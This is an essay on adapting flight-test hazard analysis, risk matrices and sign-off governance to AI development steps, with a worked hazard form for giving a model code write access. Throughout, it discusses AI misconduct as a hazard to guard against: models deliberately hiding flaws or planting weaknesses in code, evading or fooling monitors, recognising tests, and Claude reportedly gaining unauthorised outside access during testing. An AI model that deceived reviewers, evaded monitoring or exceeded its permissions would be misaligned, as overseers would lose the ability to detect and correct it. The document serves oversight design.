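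STPA doesn't examine a model's aims. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, exclude alignment from the scope of their STPA framework and leave open whether it could apply to AI with general or superhuman abilities. They studied a simple arrangement of controller and controlled process, and had not fully dealt with groups of agents or systems that modify their own training. Those arrangements are hard to analyse because STPA's second stage requires analysts to draw who controls whom, and a model that helps to train its successor is both controller and controlled process.

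### Three methods applied to a generic AI company

In June 2026 Carlucci and colleagues tried STPA and two related methods on their generic AI company and its coding agent. They assumed the company already had reasonable safeguards, including monitoring, human review and sandboxes, and asked what could still go wrong.

Carlucci and colleagues first considered older methods. A fault tree works back from an accident to the failures that could have produced it. They set it aside because it relies on finding broken parts and an identifiable trigger, and a gradual loss of control may have neither. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component can fail, and is less suited to harm that arises when all the components work. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts go through a process stage by stage and ask how each stage could depart from its intended design. This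 assumes that each stage has a clear purpose, but an AI agent might actively work against its controls. Calculating probabilities was also unsuitable, because there is no record of catastrophic losses of control from which to estimate them.

They may have dismissed the older methods too quickly. The misconfigured test environment that gave Claude internet access was an ordinary faulty component, and FMEA might well have caught it. A company could use FMEA for its sandboxes and locks, and STPA for the people and software around them.

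Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis is a method for finding gaps in a description of how an organisation is meant to work. Carlucci and colleagues wrote the description themselves from safety frameworks, company reports and laws, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies, including controls with no named decision-maker. For STPA, they listed six losses and eight hazards, and drew a control structure in which a safety team, a software engineer and the agent all act on the codebase. Their list of unsafe commands includes a shutdown order that comes too late. They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to study six activities in the company's daily work, which showed how monitoring can end up poorly matched to a new model.

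This last method revealed two more problems that directly affect code review. Reviewers usually see the agent's explanation along with its code, so they tend to check whether the code fits the explanation. Carlucci and colleagues think this would affect even careful reviewers with plenty of time. The other problem builds up over months, as the agent writes more of the tests, documentation and existing code that people use to judge new work. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests may come to reflect it.

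Carlucci and colleagues relied on public documents, and they admit that other analysts would probably draw different diagrams and list different hazards. They also declined to rank the hazards, because doing so would take incident records that only the developers have. The last method assumes that everyone in the system is doing their best, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately adapts to avoid its monitors. Their list is therefore a good starting point for the people writing a company's own hazard analysis, who can check each item against the controls the company actually runs.

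### A completed form

The form below is for an invented company that wants to give a newly trained model write access to its code. The form leaves out the severity and probability ratings, and its numbers only show how precise the entries should be. The hazard and several of the causes are adapted from Carlucci and colleagues.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | For 14 days, 20 engineers may use the new model to write code for three internal tools. The approval covers one checkpoint and the permissions listed in the test plan. |
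| Hazard | The model puts a harmful change into shared code, and nobody recognises the change as harmful before it takes effect. |
| Cause A | The model makes a mistake, or does something harmful to complete its task. |
| Cause B | The model deliberately hides a flaw in its work. |
| Cause C | Somebody sets the model's permissions wrongly, so that it can change more than the plan allows. |
| Cause D | The reviewer relies on the model's explanation instead of examining the code. |
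| Cause E | The monitor misses signs of trouble because staff tuned it on the previous model. |
| Cause F | The automatic tests share the model's blind spots because an earlier version of the model wrote them. |
| Effect | Staff run faulty or insecure software. At worst, an intruder or the model uses the flaw to reach model weights or the systems that train and monitor other models. |
| Minimising procedure 1 (A, B, C) | Before the first session, the platform engineer will block the model's write access to all code for training, evaluation, monitoring and security, and remove any keys to other systems. |
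| Minimising procedure 2 (A, B) | On days 1 to 7, the model will work only on copies of the tools. The trial lead will compare its faults with a written forecast every evening. From day 8 it may make up to ten changes a day to the real tools, if the trial lead and an independent reviewer both record that the forecast was accurate. |
| Minimising procedure 3 (C) | The code system must reject any change that lacks a human reviewer's approval. A security engineer will test this lock before the first session and after every change to its settings. |
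| Minimising procedure 4 (B, E) | Before day 1, the monitoring team will test the monitor on harmless planted flaws in the new model's style, with a pass mark fixed in advance. From day 8, the monitor must report on each change before anyone can accept it. |
| Minimising procedure 5 (D) | For every change, a reviewer from outside the trial team will read the code and write down what it does before opening the model's explanation. |
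| Minimising procedure 6 (F) | Before day 8, an engineer will write new security tests for each tool without AI help and store them where the model cannot read them. |
| Corrective action 1 | If anyone suspects a harmful change, the duty engineer will immediately withdraw the model's write access and end its sessions. |
| Corrective action 2 | The release engineer will restore each tool to its last version from before the trial, and withdraw any software built from later versions. |
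| Corrective action 3 | The security team will replace every password and key that the affected tools could reach. |
| Corrective action 4 | Two engineers from outside the trial will re-examine every change the model has made, including those that reviewers accepted. |
| Residual risk | A flaw that passes the monitor, the tests and the reviewer could remain in one of the three tools after the trial. |
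| Comments | Results of the model's alignment tests; earlier incidents found in the archive. |

The analysis lists "the model is misaligned" as a cause, in more concrete words, rather than as a hazard. Nobody would know when a model became misaligned, so nobody could write a corrective action that starts at that moment. A harmful change in shared code works better as a hazard because people can look for it and reverse it, whatever the model's motives were.

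The reviewer's habits also count as a cause. People are easy to leave out of a hazard analysis. The one for the SpaceShipTwo spaceplane, for example, omitted the possibility that a pilot might unlock the tail too early.

The minimising procedures are listed roughly in the Center's order of preference, and the first does the most to limit the worst effect. It is also the one staff will most want to relax, because a model that can't work on training code is less useful to the people who train models. If the company later lifts this restriction, it will need a new form, because the effect will then be much worse.

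Every corrective action depends on somebody noticing the flaw. Everyone at a test site knows when a rotor blade comes off, but a hidden weakness in a program may go unnoticed for months. This is probably the biggest difference between the two kinds of form. A board should therefore spend much of its time on procedure 4, asking how many planted flaws the monitor missed and how closely the planted flaws resembled what a capable model would write. Even a good score would not prove that the monitor can catch real deception, because staff can only imitate deception they have thought of.

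Procedure 6 would be expensive at a company where AI already writes most of the code, and a board might accept it only for security tests. The trial would also need forms for other hazards. Carlucci and colleagues list separate hazards for an agent that works faster than its overseers can respond and for a company that has become too dependent on an agent to shut it down.

### Risk reports and safety cases

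AI companies publish documents that cover some of the same material. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Mylius shows how to build one from STPA. The safety case's main claim is that the system is safe to deploy. The argument divides this claim into the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to each loss, the commands that could be unsafe and the scenarios that could lead to those commands, until it reaches evidence that a specific measure is in place. If an incident disproves an assumption, the safety case's writers can trace which claims depended on it.

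Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is also structured as an argument. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It then assesses particular pathways to catastrophe and lists the limits of the analysis. Earlier reports also used pathways. The April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview had six. In one of them, which is close to cause B on the form, a model plants weaknesses in code to help later misaligned models. The update also had a section on observations that could change the assessment.

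These reports explain at length why a model probably has no harmful aims, which the hazard form does badly. A board would need that evidence to judge how likely cause B is. But the August report has only about two pages supporting the claim that the threat modelling is sufficient, although the rest of the argument depends on having found the right threats. A systematic search such as STPA would better support that claim.

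The reports also cover models across the whole company, while a hazard form covers one step. The August report groups its safeguards by type, with monitoring in one part of an appendix and code review, sandboxes and weight security in another. Readers have to piece together what would stop a specific cause from producing a specific hazard. A hazard form lists each safeguard next to its cause, along with the person responsible for it.

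Corrective actions seem to be the weakest part. The April report listed responses to an incident, such as undoing its consequences and patching the safeguards. But as Carlucci and colleagues point out, Anthropic also said in the report that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations caught misaligned models. A reviewer would have an obvious reason to question a hazard form that listed a corrective action nobody had tried.

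The reports are also slow to connect a new danger to a change in the work. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic later explained that the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The company improved its security and alignment practices that month but described the changes in a separate announcement. A hazard form would have listed the misconfigured connection as a new cause, and the tests could not have resumed until someone wrote a procedure to guard against it and a commander signed again.

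Anthropic may keep something closer to a hazard form for its own review before internal deployment. Publishing one in full would be risky because a list of safeguards and their weak points would help an attacker, and perhaps a model that read it. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summaries of operational data and giving a designated auditor confidential access to all of it. The same compromise would suit hazard forms.

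## Rating the risk of an AI development step

The invented company's form for the write-access trial still needs severity and probability ratings, because the overall rating determines how senior the signer must be. Flight testers find the overall rating on a grid called a risk assessment matrix, with severity along the top and probability down the side.

### The matrix

The team picks the most reasonable credible outcome of each hazard, assuming that every planned precaution is in place, and then judges how likely that outcome is. The Air Force Test Center uses four levels of severity and five of probability:

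| Probability over the whole approval | Catastrophic: a death, a lost aircraft or at least $2.5 million | Critical: severe injury, or $600,000 to $2.5 million | Marginal: minor injury, or $60,000 to $600,000 | Negligible: less than $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: above 10% | HIGH | HIGH | MEDIUM | LOW |
| B: 1% to 10% | HIGH | HIGH | MEDIUM | LOW |
| C: 0.1% to 1% | HIGH | MEDIUM | LOW | NEGLIGIBLE |
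| D: one in a million to 0.1% | MEDIUM | LOW | NEGLIGIBLE | NEGLIGIBLE |
| E: below one in a million | LOW | NEGLIGIBLE | NEGLIGIBLE | NEGLIGIBLE |

The probability covers the whole approval period. Suppose a plan has 40 flights, each with a 0.05% chance of losing the aircraft. The chance for a single flight would fall in level D, but the chance over the whole plan is about 2%, which is level B, so the hazard is rated HIGH instead of MEDIUM.

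The Center acknowledges that failure probabilities are hard to compute with confidence for new, complex and often unproven systems, so it also describes each level in words. Level A includes tests beyond an aircraft's design limits and tests similar to one that ended in a mishap. Level E is for work that stays within the design limits and is covered by normal procedures. An AI model has no design limits, but a company can still compare a planned test with earlier ones that went wrong. Claude has already gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, so a board should initially rate that hazard at level A for the next such test and lower the rating only when the team shows what has changed.

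The board then rates the test as a whole. The overall rating can't be lower than that of the worst hazard, and the Center notes that the combined risk is often higher than the risk from any single hazard. Suppose a plan has ten independent hazards, each with a 0.03% chance of a catastrophic mishap. Each hazard rates MEDIUM, but the chance of at least one mishap is about 0.3%, which is level C and therefore HIGH. Reviewers also allow for hazards missing from the list. If they lack the information to rate a test, the safety office can reconvene them later.

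Unlike the Air Force, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has teams rate the risk before counting any precautions, so that the right level of management oversees the test (*Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management*, 2021). The FAA also has a rating above high, called "avoid", which forbids the test unless the team can reduce the probability or the consequence. The Air Force has no such rating, although a board may advise against flying.

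An AI company should probably copy the FAA on both points. Nobody knows in advance how well a safeguard will work on a new model, so a rating that assumes it works is hard to defend. A company that approves its own models also needs at least one risk rating that its managers have no authority to accept.

### Losses beyond the top of the scale

The highest severity level has no upper limit, which causes trouble when the possible losses are very large. Compare two hazards:

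- A $1 billion loss with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has an expected cost of $100,000. It is Catastrophic at level D, so it rates MEDIUM.
- A $2.5 million loss with a probability of 1% has an expected cost of $25,000. It is Catastrophic on the boundary between levels B and C, so it rates HIGH either way.

The hazard with four times the expected cost gets the lower rating. The Air Force's matrix doesn't follow expected cost closely for small losses either, since an almost certain loss of $500,000 rates only MEDIUM. But here both hazards are in the same column, so the 400-fold difference between their losses doesn't affect the rating. This matters less in flight testing, where the loss is usually limited to an aircraft, its crew and whatever the aircraft hits.

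The Center multiplies cost by probability to decide which cells count as NEGLIGIBLE. It calls the product "equivalent cost risk" and sets the limit at $600, which is $60,000 times 1%. This works for the three lower severity levels because each has a maximum cost. Extending the calculation to higher severity would make the matrix stricter. The lowest expected cost that now rates HIGH is $2,500, or $2.5 million times 0.1%. If that threshold applied to every loss, a $1 billion loss would rate HIGH at any probability above 1 in 400,000.

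A fifth severity level could begin where California law already draws a line. The state's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). For a longer scale, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose six levels:

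| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

They combine these with probability bands, each ten times as wide as the one below, and score the result from 0 to 9. The $1 billion hazard scores 3 and the $2.5 million one is too small to appear, so the larger hazard now ranks higher, as it should.

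The steps are fairly arbitrary. Wisakanto and colleagues set the numbers of deaths by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, so that the gaps widen as harm spreads through society. Their dollar figures work out at $10 million per death on four levels and $1 million or less on the other two, which may be a mistake. A company could choose other figures, but it should settle them before it has a model waiting for approval.

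New severity levels would also need new probability levels. The Air Force's level D covers a thousandfold range, so a $1 billion loss at that level could have an expected cost from $1,000 to $1 million. A $1 trillion loss with a probability of one in ten million has an expected cost of $100,000, but it rates LOW.

Some of the worst losses have no obvious price. The Center counts the cost of damaged and destroyed assets, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals intact, so the direct cost is close to zero. A company would have to assign such losses to a severity level by description, as the Air Force does with deaths. It would also have to rate the worst outcome, not only the most reasonable credible one. In the write-access trial, the most reasonable credible outcome is probably a few days of repairs, while the worst is an intruder reaching the weights. A board should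 see both ratings.

Multiplying probability by severity stops being useful at the highest severity level. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and concludes that risk assessment has to be rigorous and specific to its context. If severity is infinite, every step with any such chance has the same infinite expected harm, and the board can no longer tell a reckless step from a careful one. The company could instead set a maximum probability for the highest severity level and treat any step above it as "avoid".

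### How many clean trials a low probability needs

Writing a longer severity scale is mostly a matter of agreeing on it. Evidence for the probabilities is harder to get.

Suppose a model completes n test sessions without a failure. If the chance of failure in each session is p, the chance of n clean sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which is the highest failure rate still plausible given the result. The company therefore needs about 3,000 clean sessions to show that the chance of failure is below 0.1%.

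That is the chance for one session, but the matrix uses the chance over the whole period. If the approval covers a million sessions and the chance of any failure must stay below 0.1%, the chance in each session must stay below about one in a billion. Showing this takes about 3 billion trials without a failure.

Approving fewer sessions reduces the number of trials needed, but supporting a claim of 0.1% risk always takes about 3,000 times as many clean trials as the approval has sessions. Experience in use accumulates too slowly to provide the missing trials. After a million sessions without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate still allows a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next million.

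In the write-access trial, 20 engineers who each start ten sessions a day would run 2,800 sessions in 14 days. About 80,000 test sessions without a failure would support a claim that the chance of any failure during the trial is below 10%, and automated testing could perhaps run that many. Supporting a claim that the chance is below 0.1% would take about 8.4 million.

If the worst outcome is theft of the weights, and the board calls that Catastrophic, the 80,000 trials put the hazard at level B and the risk is HIGH. Ten times as many trials would move the hazard to level C, but the risk would still be HIGH. The company would do better to show that the model can't reach the weights. If the worst remaining outcome is $100,000 of repairs, the hazard is Marginal, and the risk at level B is MEDIUM. The access controls might fail, but a security engineer can test them without predicting the model's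 behavior.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance of failure. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a situation that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too, and 3,000 variations on a few tasks provide far less evidence than 3,000 different tasks. The figures also assume that the trials represent real use, which is doubtful if the model can recognise a test. Finally, they assume that someone can tell whether a trial failed, which is difficult when the failure is a hidden flaw in a program.

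The estimated probability also depends on which event the board rates. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that harm can be improbable in one interaction but probable across all users over a year. When nobody has observed a failure, one statistician may estimate its probability as zero, while another who starts from a prior belief will estimate it above zero. To be cautious, a board could use an upper bound, which deliberately overestimates the risk, and record the bound and the number of trials next to each rating.

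Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite the FAA's rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 aircraft years. Nobody tests an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of its parts. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that a neural network doesn't divide into components that allow this calculation.

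Three safeguards that each miss one harmful change in 1,000 would together miss one in a billion if they failed independently. Jackson and colleagues found that most current AI risk models assume this kind of independence, though the assumption can rarely be justified. Safeguards can fail together because a model that can hide a flaw from the monitor is probably also good at hiding it from the reviewer.

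### Attempts to model the risk in numbers

When testers can't count failures, they can break an accident into steps and estimate each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, does this for cyberattacks by criminals and spies who use AI. It presents nine models, each for one type of attacker and target. Each model multiplies four quantities to get the expected damage per year: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

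The researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and first used past cases and threat reports to estimate the risk without AI. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how much AI would change each quantity in that estimate if it could solve tasks of a given difficulty. The experts gave ranges, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, language models gave the estimates in place of experts. A simulation then drew thousands of values from the ranges to produce a spread of possible damage.

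The results suggested that the AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But the models' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' figures for the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Levels B and C each span a tenfold range of probability, so a disagreement of that size would move a hazard by a whole level.

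Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They didn't model how defenders would respond, entirely new kinds of attack, or the rare disasters that may account for much of the expected harm. The estimates also go out of date quickly. For attacks on large infrastructure, the simulated experts thought AI could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, by 1 September 2026 a suitably equipped model could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every move. SaferAI had also estimated the risk from AI that could solve every task in its chosen tests, and those figures are probably more relevant now.

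Nobody has checked such models against the disasters they are meant to anticipate, because those disasters haven't happened. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues say the models cover only some of the possible scenarios and so may give only a lower bound on the risk. That is a serious fault in a document meant to show that a step is safe enough. It matters less when a board wants to know which precaution to strengthen, since two models can give different estimates of the total damage and still rank the precautions in the same order.

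Researchers disagree about whether the method can extend to loss of control. Murray and colleagues say in their methodology paper that they designed it to apply there too, though they tested it mainly on cyberattacks and expect other fields to need adaptations. Carlucci and colleagues think it fails at every stage, because there are no past catastrophes to count and no agreed way to divide a loss of control into quantifiable steps. Tests of a model's propensities, or what it tends to do rather than what it can do, are also too immature to supply the missing numbers. The two positions are closer than they look, since Jakub Kryś of SaferAI worked on both the cyber models and this critique.

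For now Carlucci and colleagues have the better case. The cyber models depend on decades of records about attackers, and Jackson and colleagues confirm that loss of control has no equivalent of the MITRE catalogue. Propensity tests may improve first. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a score meant to predict failures. The researchers tested it in contained scenarios, such as AI agents undermining one another or cooperating to bypass a restriction, because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating the model's use on internal coding traffic.

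Work of this kind could give a board the rate of fairly common misbehaviour per session, which would be a real improvement on guesswork. But even if a score correctly ranked models from safer to riskier, the board could not tell from it whether a given trial belongs in level B or level D.

### Capability thresholds in place of probabilities

Developers mostly avoid the problem by measuring what a model can do instead of how much risk it creates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a company must add safeguards. For example, OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which Astra was the company's first model to reach, depends on a model's ability to find and exploit flaws, not on an estimate of how likely an attack is.

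A capability threshold helps a board choose the matrix's column (severity) more than its row (probability). The company then adds safeguards as though somebody were likely to misuse the ability, which is reasonable when the probability is unknown. OpenAI was also cautious in August, when it tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. A board that has no good estimate of a probability could likewise use the highest level that the evidence does not rule out.

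But the board can't tell from a threshold when the safeguards are good enough. Murray and colleagues object that a company that never measures risk cannot know how much its precautions reduce it. A threshold also doesn't account for exposure. Astra is at the same level whether 20 engineers use it for two weeks or the whole company uses it for a year, although an accident is much more likely in the second case. And two models with equal skills get the same level even if one is much more likely to deceive its users.

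A company could combine the two approaches by using limits on risk to help set limits on capability, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests. The company would first decide the highest probability of a $1 billion loss that it will accept. Its analysts would then estimate which abilities would push the probability past that limit, given the planned safeguards, number of users and permissions, and the evaluators would test for those abilities. The estimate would still be rough, but reviewers could debate it months before the model existed. The analysts would have to redo it if the number of users or their permissions changed.

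## Reviewing and deciding inside the company

The safety review board at Edwards advises on tests but does not approve or reject them. It can recommend against flying all or part of a test. Under the Air Force Test Center's policy, the test execution authority decides whether the risk is unacceptable. If a board rated the write-access trial MEDIUM, someone else would still have to approve it.

The policy doesn't explain why a committee rates the risk and one person approves the test, but the reasons are fairly easy to guess. If the committee also approved the test, responsibility would be spread over half a dozen people instead of resting with one person who has to answer for the decision. The committee's members, who don't need the result themselves, would also start to weigh how badly the programme needed the data, which would make their rating less reliable.

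### What the independence rules prevent

Reviewers may go easy on a plan because they want the data or because they helped write it. The Air Force Test Center therefore excludes anyone with a vested interest in the test's success, anyone directly responsible for the safety plan, and the project's own pilots and engineers. Reviewers should come from outside the test unit, especially when the team expects a MEDIUM or HIGH rating, but the policy allows reviewers from inside it. The plan's author may nominate reviewers if the chair asks, and the chair can reject them or add others.

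If a board that includes the team's colleagues rates a test as riskier than the team did, the chair must consider a second review with different people, because outsiders might rate the risk even higher.

The rules for the chair are stricter. The organisation that will carry out the test may not control or influence the chair, who must be able to communicate directly with the commander. Otherwise a manager with a deadline could pressure the chair or withhold a bad finding from the commander. The 2022 edition of the policy also lets the board send the paperwork straight to the signer instead of through every commander in between, though those commanders can still comment.

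The signer, by contrast, belongs to the chain of command of the organisation that runs the test. The Center requires independent advice but leaves the decision with the person in charge. That commander probably wants the test to succeed, which could bias the decision, but an outsider would be accepting a risk to other people's crews and aircraft and would have less power to change the plan.

The expected signer should also not attend the board's meeting. The Center worries that the signer's presence could sway the assessment or undermine the chair. An engineer will find it harder to call a test HIGH risk just after the commander has explained how much depends on it. In extraordinary circumstances the signer may attend, but may not take part or vote.

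How senior the signer must be depends on the board's rating:

| Overall risk | Who signs | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| LOW | Squadron commander | The group commander receives notice, unless the risk is NEGLIGIBLE |
| MEDIUM | Group commander | The wing commander receives notice |
| HIGH | Commander of the Center, who may delegate the decision in writing to a wing commander | The wing commander and the Center's safety chief give their views first, and headquarters receives notice |

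This keeps a squadron from taking risks whose losses would fall on the whole Center. Commanders may pass a decision up to the next level if they are uneasy about it. For LOW and MEDIUM risks, a deputy can stand in for an absent commander, but if the deputy is also away, the decision moves up rather than further down.

The ban on approval by silence stops a team from sending in a plan on Friday and flying on Monday because nobody objected. It also means that someone always signs the approval, so investigators can ask that person why the test went ahead.

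The Center also wants the signer to know about disagreements. Each reviewer gives a separate assessment of the overall risk, with reasons, before the chair tries to reconcile them. A reviewer who still disagrees should write a comment for the signer, in addition to the chair's note in the summary. If the signer asks for a briefing, it should cover any dispute between the board and the test team. A commander who saw only a MEDIUM rating would not know whether the board was unanimous or its only flutter specialist had argued for HIGH.

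These rules don't make the system fully independent, because the organisation still supervises itself. The Center's commander approves the policy, can waive it, and signs for the most dangerous tests, although higher Air Force rules still apply after a waiver.

### The same ladder in an AI company

The invented company could copy most of this for its write-access trial. If the security engineer's tests show that the model cannot reach the weights, the trial might be rated MEDIUM, and the head of research could sign. If the model might reach them, the risk is HIGH and the chief executive would have to sign. No one could sign for a step rated "avoid". The chair of the review board should not report to the head of research, whose projects come before the board most often.

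Approval for HIGH-risk steps is harder to arrange, because everyone in the company works for the person who gives it. At Edwards, even the Center's commander reports to a headquarters, which is told about every HIGH-risk test before it happens. The closest equivalent in a company is the board of directors, so the chair of the safety review board would need the right to go to the directors without the chief executive's permission.

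A strict reading of "no vested interest" would also disqualify nearly every employee who owns shares. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public on 19 November 2026. A safety researcher with shares in such a company stands to lose money if a delayed release disappoints investors. Air Force reviewers have careers to consider, but no such financial stake.

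A company could reduce reviewers' conflicts of interest by choosing people whose bonuses and promotions don't depend on the model, and by putting at least one person without shares in the company on every board that considers a HIGH-risk step. It probably can't eliminate these conflicts while it relies on its own staff, and few outsiders know enough about its systems to replace staff reviewers.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

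OpenAI's arrangement looks most like the one at Edwards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders from different parts of the company. The group reviews whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It may recommend approving a deployment, evaluating the model further or strengthening the protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI has divided the work this way since the first version of the framework in December 2023. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach, but the company has since begun to rewrite it.

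The comparison is weaker on independence. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are company leaders, so some may be judging safeguards their own teams built. The chair of an Air Force safety review board would have to keep such people off the board, though they could still answer its questions.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors, sits above the company's leadership. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to Delaware's attorney general under which the committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would permit it. The committee can therefore overrule the chief executive on releases, but it is less clear that it could stop a training run.

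Under the policy Anthropic has had in force since July 2026, the company's experts draft a risk report and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, a staff member who carries out the safety framework, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about any development or deployment plans that depend on it. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

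The scaling officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees its implementation and receives reports of breaches. The commander of the Air Force Test Center combines several roles too, but gets a recommendation from a chair whom the test organisation doesn't control. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent chair and relies instead on sending the full report to at least 200 employees. Staff can also report a breach to an executive who doesn't answer to the scaling officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a director.

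Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of a decision after the two executives have made it. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company, and the Trust can elect some of the company's directors. Since April 2026, Anthropic (2026) has let the Trust request an outside review of a risk report and has required its approval for the choice of reviewers, but neither power lets the Trust stop anything.

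In one case, the board and the Trust must both approve a risk report before Anthropic can act on it. This applies when a major part of the argument for proceeding is that Anthropic adds little risk because competitors are imposing similar risks anyway. GovAI describes this as a commitment for special cases. It makes sense to scrutinize this argument, because a company in a race can nearly always make it.

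But Anthropic's rule depends on the kind of argument made for a step, while the Air Force's depends on the size of the risk. Anthropic's directors could learn of a very risky step only after the executives had approved it, as long as the argument for it didn't rely on competitors. The simplest fix would be to also require the directors' approval for any step above a fixed level of risk.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has been less specific about who decides. Its February 2025 version required a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, an early sign of a dangerous capability. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" would approve the plan, and the framework gave three internal councils as examples. This lets the company match the council to the problem, but a researcher reading the framework could not tell whose approval was needed, whereas a test team at Edwards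 always knows.

### The missing authority to pause

Carlucci and colleagues, whose generic developer draws on the frameworks of all three companies, found four tasks with no named owner:

- keeping the rules on what a model may access up to date
- assessing the catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- reporting incidents to the regulator
- pausing a model, restricting it or rerouting its work, for example to a weaker model that the company trusts more, or to people

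They found that the published frameworks name an executive-level safety officer who may authorise temporary internal deployment of a model before a full audit is complete, but nobody who can restrict a deployment.

The safety officer in their table also makes "scaling decisions", which include restricting a model's capability level, the intensity of training or the scope of deployment. The officer can therefore refuse the next step, and the gap is limited to models already in use that turn out to be worse than expected. Carlucci and colleagues also found no channel through which the officer would learn how earlier decisions had worked out, so the officer might not know that there was anything to reverse.

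They don't claim that companies lack such a person in practice, since the frameworks may leave out an internal role. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that is appropriate. The chief executive and the scaling officer would presumably make that decision, because they decide on development plans. But knowing that the company is free to pause doesn't help a night-shift engineer who needs to know whom to call.

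Naming the person who can narrow a deployment matters more than naming the person who can widen it. A team that wants more access for its agent will find out whom to ask and keep asking, but teams rarely ask for less. Whoever narrows a deployment has to notice the problem alone, interrupt colleagues' work and risk being wrong, so if nobody in particular has that power, it will probably go unused.

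At Edwards, the team can pause a test if it suspects a problem, but it needs the person who signed off on the test to resume it. A company's framework could similarly let any employee on duty reduce a model's permissions, but allow only the person who signed the original approval, or someone more senior, to restore them.

### OpenAI's "Critical" decision

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that a rating can leave a lot undecided. On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it told the public the next day. OpenAI acted quickly and was right not to wait for proof.

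The rating allowed further work but required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. OpenAI responded by expanding monitoring and pausing workloads. Someone then had to judge which safeguards were sufficient and which workloads could continue.

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have advised and the leadership would have decided. There seems to be no public record of who approved the work that continued, what risk that person accepted, or whether the advisers agreed. Later tests by the UK AI Security Institute supported the rating, but that doesn't show that the decision based on it was sound.

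When a flight test's rating rises from MEDIUM to HIGH, the test needs a new signature from the Center's commander or a delegate. At OpenAI, the leadership makes the final decision on both High and Critical models, so a more dangerous model requires stricter safeguards but not a more senior decision-maker. OpenAI could fix this by having the Safety and Security Committee give the first approval for work on a Critical model.

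A short approval record would have answered most of the outstanding questions. It could name the decision-maker and list the workloads covered, the risk left after the safeguards, and any dissent. The public version could leave out technical details that would help an attacker. The record would also help OpenAI, because the next person to change Astra's permissions would know exactly what the previous one had allowed.

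### Anthropic's delay and its hold on releases

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the purpose was to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

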